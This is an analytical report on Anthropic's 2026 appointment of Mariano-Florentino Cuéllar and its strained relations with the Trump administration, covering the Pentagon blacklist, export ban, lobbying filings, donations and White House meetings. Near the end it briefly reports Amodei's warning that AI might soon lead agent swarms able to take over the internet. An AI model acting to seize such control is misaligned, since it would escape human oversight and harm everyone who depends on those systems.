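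The coverage also rarely mentioned the dispute over state AI laws. Dastin, The Next Web and 中财网 all mentioned SB 53, but only as part of Cuéllar's record. None explained that the administration was trying to override such laws, so their readers could not tell that this part of his record might count against him in Washington.

The articles covered two of the four disputes. They did not mention the European Union, whose Commission had gained its enforcement powers over companies like Anthropic two days before the announcement. An article could have explained Cuéllar's appointment as a response to EU regulation, which would have fitted the timing at least as well as the disputes did.

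### Evidence for the three claims

The claim that Anthropic made the hire during the conflicts can be checked against the dates of the announcement and the court filings, with little reliance on news coverage. It is true of the Pentagon dispute, which was still before two courts, but less accurate for the export ban, which had already ended.

The evidence that the job includes relations with Washington is also strong, because it comes from Anthropic, a reliable source on its own executive's duties. The company announced that Cuéllar would lead "government relationships worldwide", and its spokesperson confirmed to Dastin that this included the US government. Neither statement indicates how much of his time will go to Washington and how much to other capitals, and the articles do not cover how he will divide the work with Sarah Heck, the existing head of policy.

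The claim that Anthropic hired Cuéllar because of the conflicts could mean that it created the post because of them, or that it wanted the post anyway and chose him because it thought he could ease them. No article quotes anyone at Anthropic on either point. Business Today has a section headed "Why did Anthropic choose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar?", but it only summarizes his career and Dastin's reporting. Anthropic declined to let Reuters interview him, so he did not explain why he took the job either.

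Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the conflicts influenced the appointment. In January, when Anthropic announced that Cuéllar was joining the Trust, he planned to return to Stanford in the summer. The blacklist and the export ban both came between then and August, and Anthropic probably considered them when it chose its head of government relations that summer.

Other changes in the same months may also help explain the appointment. Legaltech News discussed the hire in the context of a possible stock market listing as well as government scrutiny. A company about to sell shares has separate reasons to want an experienced executive in charge of political risk. The former general counsel's new job, which Law360 reported, also suggests the company was expanding its government work well beyond Washington.

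Anthropic may have given Cuéllar a senior post mainly because it had become a much larger company that needed more senior managers. It had created a similar post before the blacklist, in November 2025, when it promoted Sasha de Marigny to be its first chief communications officer. She reported to Daniela Amodei, as Cuéllar would. Axios attributed the expansion of de Marigny's team to the company's growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $7 billion that October, and Microsoft and Nvidia had just announced their investment in the company.

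Anthropic had also started trying to repair relations with the administration before Cuéllar joined. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flies Staff To Washington To Patch Up White House Dispute* (2026) described the company's technical staff as doing this in June. When Lutnick said in September that he now trusted Anthropic, Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, credited the co-founder Tom Brown with helping to repair the relationship and did not mention Cuéllar. Most of that work took place before Cuéllar joined, so it is little evidence of how well he has done the job.

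The conflicts were probably one reason for the appointment, but it is hard to judge from the coverage whether they mattered more than the company's growth, its coming share sale or its expansion abroad. A record of when Anthropic decided to create the post would help. If the company had planned it before February, the blacklist could not have been the original reason, though it could still have affected the choice of Cuéllar.

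### The "consensus builder" and his friend

The spokesperson's description is the closest thing in the coverage to an official explanation of why Anthropic chose Cuéllar. Dastin paraphrased the spokesperson as saying that the company had wanted a consensus builder with wide experience of government and knowledge of AI. This is some evidence of how Anthropic wanted people to see his role. The company might have described him differently if it had planned to fight the administration harder. Companies praise the people they hire, so the description isn't independent evidence that Cuéllar can build consensus.

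Still, it is unclear from the remark, as Dastin reported it, who needs to reach a consensus. It could equally be Trump's officials, European regulators, members of Congress or the many governments that want access to Anthropic's models. Dastin connected the description to Trump only in the next sentence, without citing a source.

Cass told Reuters that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions and would try to find the root of any disagreement. He expected Cuéllar's approach to produce "good deliberative policymaking with the administration". Cass is a conservative, so his support counts for more than a Democrat's would. He is also a friend of Cuéllar's; they met several years ago and started holding bipartisan lunch discussions.

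Dastin and The Next Web, which repeated part of the quotation, both disclosed the friendship. Cass has seen Cuéllar talk with people who disagree with him, and the lunches are slight evidence that Cuéllar seeks out conservatives. But a friend is unlikely to give a reporter a harsh assessment on the day of a big appointment. Cass's prediction also covered only how Cuéllar would treat the administration, though how it would treat him was less certain.

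Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who was chief justice of California throughout Cuéllar's time on the court, told The Daily Journal by email that he was "a problem solver and a peace maker" who could "bring down the temperature in the room". Her account supports the spokesperson's description independently of Reuters. However, she was describing judges who had to decide cases together, while Trump's officials don't have to reach an agreement with Anthropic.

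None of the seven full articles quotes anyone from the administration, or a Republican who doubted Cuéllar was the right choice. Everyone who assessed him in the articles either worked for Anthropic or knew and liked him.

### An Obama veteran in Trump's Washington

Cuéllar was an odd choice if Anthropic mainly wanted to win over Republicans, because he had worked for Democratic presidents and on California's AI policy. Dastin mentioned Obama and Trump in the same sentence but did not ask whether Cuéllar's background might be a problem.

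In February 2026, Anthropic added Chris Liddell, an official from Trump's first term, to its board. This showed that it could recruit someone with closer ties to Trump than its August appointee had. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* described tensions between Anthropic and the White House as background to Liddell's appointment, and journalists gave much the same background in August, when the appointee was a veteran of the Obama administration. They could have used it for almost any senior hire that year, so it is poor evidence of why Anthropic chose a particular person.

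Anthropic itself says that party doesn't matter in its hiring. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei wrote that the company had "hired Republicans and Democrats alike" and chose people for their expertise, integrity and competence. He was defending Anthropic against David Sacks, so he had a clear incentive to say this, but the appointments of Liddell and Cuéllar are at least consistent with it.

Choosing a Democrat could also make practical sense. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a company that expects to deal with governments for decades might not want to choose its global affairs chief to suit one president. A federal AI law would almost certainly need some Democratic votes in the Senate. Foreign ministries may care more about Cuéllar's years at the Carnegie Endowment than about which American presidents he served. Anthropic also already had other people who could speak to Republicans,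 with Liddell on the board and Brown talking to Lutnick.

All of this fits a mostly global job better than one that is mostly about Trump. The headline of a profile in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts to coax the world* (Pho, 2026), also suggests a global role. The site introduced Cuéllar as "Anthropic's global face" and placed him on a path toward AI diplomacy "before Anthropic even existed". The profile appeared on 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation. That ruling gave Mission Local a fresh reason to present Cuéllar as the man sent to deal with Washington, but the site introduced him through his career instead.

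## Lobbying, meetings and official remarks before and after the appointment

Anthropic began trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration months before it appointed Cuéllar. In November 2025 it hired a lobbying firm that employed a former Trump aide. In April 2026 it discussed its new Mythos model with White House officials, and in June it negotiated an end to the export ban. Relations kept improving after August, but the known meetings involved co-founders Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, and there is no record that Cuéllar took part.

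### Staff and lobbyists

Anthropic annoyed Trump's AI officials in early 2025 by hiring former Biden staffers. After the company passed over a Republican and promoted Sarah Heck to run government relations, Jack Clark told The Information that it was adding a main contact in Washington who would report to her. He would not say which party that person belonged to.

David Sacks used the hires in his public case against Anthropic, accusing it of keeping liberal staffers to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

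Anthropic had started reaching out to Republicans by the second half of 2025. The advisory council it announced that August included Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator from Missouri. On 1 November the company became a client of Fierce Government Relations, a Washington lobbying firm, according to the firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2025). The firm assigned it Patrick Clifton, who was a special assistant to Trump from 2017 to 2019, and Jake Vreeburg, a former policy director for the Republican congresswoman Elise Stefanik. They planned to work on Trump's AI Action Plan, export controls and energy. Anthropic hired two more outside firms over the next two months. All this happened before the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

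Another Trump connection became public in April 2026. The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reported that Harrison Fields, a deputy White House press secretary from January to August 2025, was advising Anthropic as a consultant. Fields said he was not on the company's staff and did not lobby for it. The newsletter that broke the story dated his work to 2025, but Anthropic said it began in 2024. If Anthropic is right, it is unclear whether he kept consulting for the company while he worked at the White House.

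The Daily Beast suggested that Fields might have helped improve relations, but gave no example of anything he did. His consulting apparently began before the blacklist and did not prevent it. Employing people who had worked for Trump was also common in Washington by then. The Washington Examiner's *Swamp undrained* points out that Trump took his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, from the lobbying firm Ballard Partners. The firm's revenue grew by more than 350% in 2025, to over $88 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026).

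Anthropic kept Democrats on its lobbying team rather than replacing them with Republicans. In its lobbying filing for the first three months of 2026, Anthropic (2026) named three new lobbyists. One of them, Benjamin Merkel, had handled relations with the Senate for Biden's White House, and another, Justin Maturo, had worked at the Pentagon during Biden's last year. They joined a team that already included Mary Croghan, who worked in the White House and the housing department during Trump's first term, according to Legilist, a website that compiles federal lobbying reports. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products that same quarter, and the company would probably have chosen differently if it had only wanted to please him. But it also needed Democratic votes in Congress, where Merkel and Maturo had both worked.

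### What Anthropic spent on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government have to report their spending every quarter. The amounts below come from Legilist, except the most recent one, which comes from a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

| Quarter | Anthropic's spending | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $360,000 | Trump's second term begins |
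| April to June 2025 | $920,000 | The House votes to block state AI laws for ten years |
| July to September 2025 | $1,010,000 | The Pentagon signs its agreement with Anthropic |
| October to December 2025 | $840,000 | Sacks attacks the company; Amodei and the Pentagon begin negotiating by email |
| January to March 2026 | $1,560,000 | The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic |
| April to June 2026 | $1,970,000 | Mythos talks; export ban |

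Anthropic's lobbying spending rose fastest in the spring of 2025, before the Pentagon had made any demands. Its lobbyists were then working on the AI provisions of the budget bill, competition with China and export controls, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). The largest increase in dollars came in early 2026, when spending almost doubled from the previous quarter. The subjects that quarter included supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", which Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) called the heart of the dispute with the Pentagon. The blacklist probably sped up growth in lobbying that was already under way.

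Some of that growth was industry-wide. OpenAI, which the Pentagon had not blacklisted, also spent a record amount in each of the first two quarters of 2026. OpenAI's first-quarter spending rose 79% from a year earlier, while Anthropic's more than quadrupled from a much lower base.

Anthropic still spends fairly little on lobbying by the standards of the technology industry. In the second quarter Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But Anthropic spent more than Nvidia, its main opponent on chip sales to China, which reported $1.25 million.

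The filings also name the parts of government the lobbyists contacted. Anthropic listed both houses of Congress and the White House for the first quarter. It added the Commerce and Treasury departments in the second quarter, according to its *Lobbying Report* (2026). These additions fit the events of June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the export ban and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly heard Amazon's concerns, but the form does not give dates, so some of the contacts may predate the ban.

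Neither filing lists the Pentagon among the agencies lobbied, though both include military procurement as a subject. Anthropic's lobbyists took the dispute with the Pentagon to Congress and the White House. In the second quarter they worked on the proposed Secure and Accountable Military AI Act and on renewing the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth had threatened to use to obtain Claude without restrictions.

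The filings omit much of the most important activity. A company generally has to list an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work over three months. Anthropic named seven lobbyists for the second quarter. Brown and Amodei were not among them, although both dealt with senior officials in those months. The spending totals are therefore a good measure of the size of Anthropic's lobbying operation but show little about who repaired the relationship.

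*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, 23% more than in the previous quarter. This was the first quarter that overlaps with Cuéllar's time in the job. Stan's second-quarter figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million, so the group must be counting more, probably including the fees that outside lobbying firms report. Its total cannot be compared directly with the amounts in the table, and it does not show how much of the increase came from Anthropic.

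*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta remained the largest lobbying spender among the big technology companies that quarter, at $5.9 million.

### Political donations

Anthropic has spent far more on elections than on lobbying. On 12 February 2026, twelve days before Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, the company announced a $20 million donation to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). It gave another $20 million in late July (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post, 2026). The $40 million is more than five times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to June 2026.

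Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group pushing for AI regulation supports politicians from both parties. The group, whose political arm is called Public First Action, planned to back 30 to 50 candidates, and it bought its first advertisements for two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*, CNBC).

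Public First Action's main rival is Leading the Future, a political committee that wants lighter regulation and planned to spend $125 million in 2026. In the best-known contest between them, Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman from Manhattan, as part of a $10 million effort by groups connected to Anthropic. Bores lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher, after Leading the Future attacked him. Earle reported that Public First Action had otherwise spent little of its money by September.

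Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, a separate and much smaller fund, on 3 April. Employees finance it with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, and it gives to candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Many companies have such funds, so this one is weak evidence about Anthropic's relations with Trump.

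Anthropic's donations to Public First and its appointment of Cuéllar, who is known for building consensus, suggest that it wanted better relations with the administration without giving up its position on regulation. The donations supported the election of people who want binding rules for AI developers, while Trump preferred voluntary promises. Anthropic made the second donation only days before it announced the appointment. The two actions are compatible, since companies often negotiate with an administration while supporting candidates who disagree with it.

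### The talks about Mythos in April

By April 2026 Anthropic was offering to help the government while also suing it. Soon after the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's designation, Clark told a Semafor conference in Washington that the company was giving officials details of Mythos and expected to talk with them further. He said that Anthropic "cares deeply about national security", according to a Reuters report cited by The Daily Beast. On 17 April Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials.

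Clark's statement is good evidence because he made it publicly and under his own name, and Judge Lin's order records the meeting with Amodei. A White House official also told The Daily Beast that the government was working with AI companies so that their models could help find and fix serious software flaws. The official did not mention Anthropic specifically, but Mythos was unusually good at this.

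The government therefore had a practical reason to talk to the company, whatever it thought of Amodei's politics. Some agencies, including NASA, were reportedly using the model that spring.

Still, the friendly talks in April did not prevent the export ban two months later, which is a reason to be cautious about the friendlier meetings in September.

The June negotiations produced a clearer result by ending the ban. Brown was "instrumental" in repairing the relationship, according to Curi, and spoke several times with Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This all happened more than a month before Cuéllar took the job.

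### Lutnick's remark

On 1 September the journalist Mike Allen asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick replied. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Curi published the exchange the next day.

This is the strongest public sign of improved relations, because Lutnick had imposed the export ban himself and was speaking on the record. His stated reason was that Anthropic had done what the government asked, by which he probably meant the promises of 30 June.

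Lutnick's answer also has limits. Allen asked about Amodei, but Lutnick answered about the company. That may mean nothing, but it fits Curi's account that personality differences had made the conflict worse. The trust Lutnick described depends on obedience, and he had kept the power to restore the ban. He runs the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, which was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court.

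On 2 September, Lutnick introduced Brown to ministers from the G20 group of large economies at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Brown praised a post by Trump in favor of data centers and mentioned Anthropic's support for the administration's pledge on electricity costs. An international audience of ministers would have suited a chief global affairs officer well, so Lutnick's choice of Brown also suggests that he gave Brown the credit. Curi concluded that Brown "offers a reset" for the company.

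### The dinner and the White House meeting

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation on Friday 25 September. On Sunday evening, Trump told reporters at Joint Base Andrews that he was having dinner with Amodei at 10 p.m., according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026). The two dined privately, according to the headline of CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

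Seven months earlier, Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", so the invitation was a real change. He was willing to spend an evening with Amodei, but that does not mean either man had changed his mind. The court ruling is a poor explanation for the dinner, because Trump's side had just won and he had no obvious need to make concessions. He may also have arranged the dinner before anyone knew how the judges would rule.

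Two days later, on 29 September, Amodei returned to the White House with other technology executives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. They signed an accord committing their companies to regulate themselves, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*.

The meeting is weaker evidence about Anthropic than the dinner, because Trump invited much of the industry. Excluding the head of a leading AI company would have been a deliberate snub, so Amodei's presence mainly shows that the administration no longer treated Anthropic as an outcast. The accord was also closer to Trump's position than to Amodei's. Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but the accord he signed was a promise of self-regulation. He could reasonably have seen it as better than nothing, and refusing to sign in front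 of the president would have been damaging.

### Other steps after August

Law360 reported in late August that the former general counsel had moved to a job working with foreign governments. The move has no obvious connection to the dispute with Trump.

Anthropic also pledged $150 million to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to scientific research. The company's lobbyists worked on funding for the program in each of the first two quarters of 2026, according to Anthropic's filing and the *Lobbying Report* that followed it, so its interest in the program began before Cuéllar's appointment and the export ban. Supporting one of the administration's programs is a sensible way to win goodwill, and the company might also gain commercially if more government scientists used Claude.

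By early October Anthropic had advertised for someone to run a "presidential engagement program" to explain AI policy to candidates from both parties "on equal terms" before the 2028 election. That person would also manage the company's political funding. Forlini reported that some experts found this unusual. Bruce Freed, who leads the Center for Political Accountability, said that companies normally deal with presidential campaigns through their government affairs staff, and that he had not seen such a formal program before.

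Freed thought the program's purpose was to shape or prevent regulation. Anthropic has tried to shape regulation, but it also endorsed California's law and gave $40 million to a group that wants more rules, which does not fit with trying to prevent regulation. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy firm, explained the program more simply, as the start of building relationships "with whomever will be in the White House in 2029".

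If Harbath is right, Anthropic was planning for a time when repairing relations with Trump would no longer matter. The program also fits Cuéllar's job, which covers policy and relations with governments. But the passages of the advertisement that Forlini quotes do not mention him, and someone else at Anthropic could have thought of the program.

### Where the conflict continued

Amodei and Trump still disagreed about how fast AI should develop. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to ABC News, he warned that without a slowdown, AI might within six to twelve months be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. Trump has rejected any regulation that could make the United States fall behind China, according to Forlini. He has also rejected Amodei's call for safeguards, according to the summary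 of the CBS News report on the dinner.

This disagreement is more basic than the dispute over Claude's contract terms, which the Pentagon could end by accepting two restrictions or changing suppliers. A president who thinks the main danger is losing to China will disagree about almost every AI law with a chief executive who thinks the main danger is moving too fast.

The Pentagon kept its designation of Anthropic in force. On 13 October, two weeks after Amodei's visit to the White House, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing. That month Emil Michael described export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line. In November Anthropic signed the Paris Call on AI safety, which the US government did not sign.

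By early December the administration was divided over Anthropic. Lutnick trusted it and Trump was willing to dine with its chief executive, but the Pentagon still treated it as a security risk. After August, relations improved mostly through remarks and meetings. The government's most valuable concession, lifting the export ban, had come earlier. The November rule on chips rented abroad also brought policy closer to Anthropic's position, though probably because of the scandal at Nvidia.

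### Cuéllar's part

Cuéllar's public record in the job is thin. He made a statement on the day of his appointment, and Pho profiled him in Mission Local on the morning of the White House meeting. Curi and ABC News do not mention him in their accounts of Lutnick's remark and the dinner. The lobbying filings for the first half of the year cover a period before he started.

He may still have played a part, since much of a diplomat's work is private. He could have prepared Amodei for the dinner or spoken to officials without any reporter hearing about it. He had been in the job for only four weeks when Lutnick said he trusted the company, but as a trustee since January, he may have advised Anthropic on the conflict before he joined it. There is direct evidence for Brown's role but not for any of these possibilities.

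### Why relations improved

Relations between Anthropic and the administration had been improving since late June, before the company appointed Cuéllar on 4 August. Trump had said in June that he no longer considered Anthropic a threat, and Lutnick had lifted the ban. Within eight weeks of the appointment, Lutnick had praised the company and Trump had invited Amodei to dinner. Relations might well have kept improving without the appointment, so the order of events does not show that Cuéllar was responsible.

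Companies tend to make appointments like this one when things have gone badly and are more likely to improve than get worse. The new person can then appear to have caused a recovery that would have happened anyway. The end of the export ban may also have led to the appointment, by giving Anthropic time to plan its government relations for the long term and to recruit someone like Cuéllar.

Other explanations have better support. Anthropic's promises in June best explain Lutnick's remark, since he said the company had done what the government asked. Brown's personal dealings with officials probably also helped, especially if their relationship with Amodei was part of the problem.

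The government needed Anthropic's models in April and still needed them in September. This need only partly explains why officials kept talking to the company while fighting it in court, because their fear of what the models could do also led to the export ban.

The court rulings explain these events less well. Judge Lin struck down much of the blacklist five days before Lutnick's interview, which might have encouraged the administration to move on from the dispute. But Lutnick's department was not the main target of her ruling, and he did not cite the ruling as a reason. Trump then met Amodei just after the government had won in the other court. If legal defeats had been making the administration more conciliatory, that victory should have made it less so.

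Better evidence of Cuéllar's influence would be an official crediting him by name, a record of a meeting he led, or a policy that changed after he negotiated over it. The most telling change would be the removal of the Pentagon's designation, because it has remained in place despite Brown's good relations with Lutnick.
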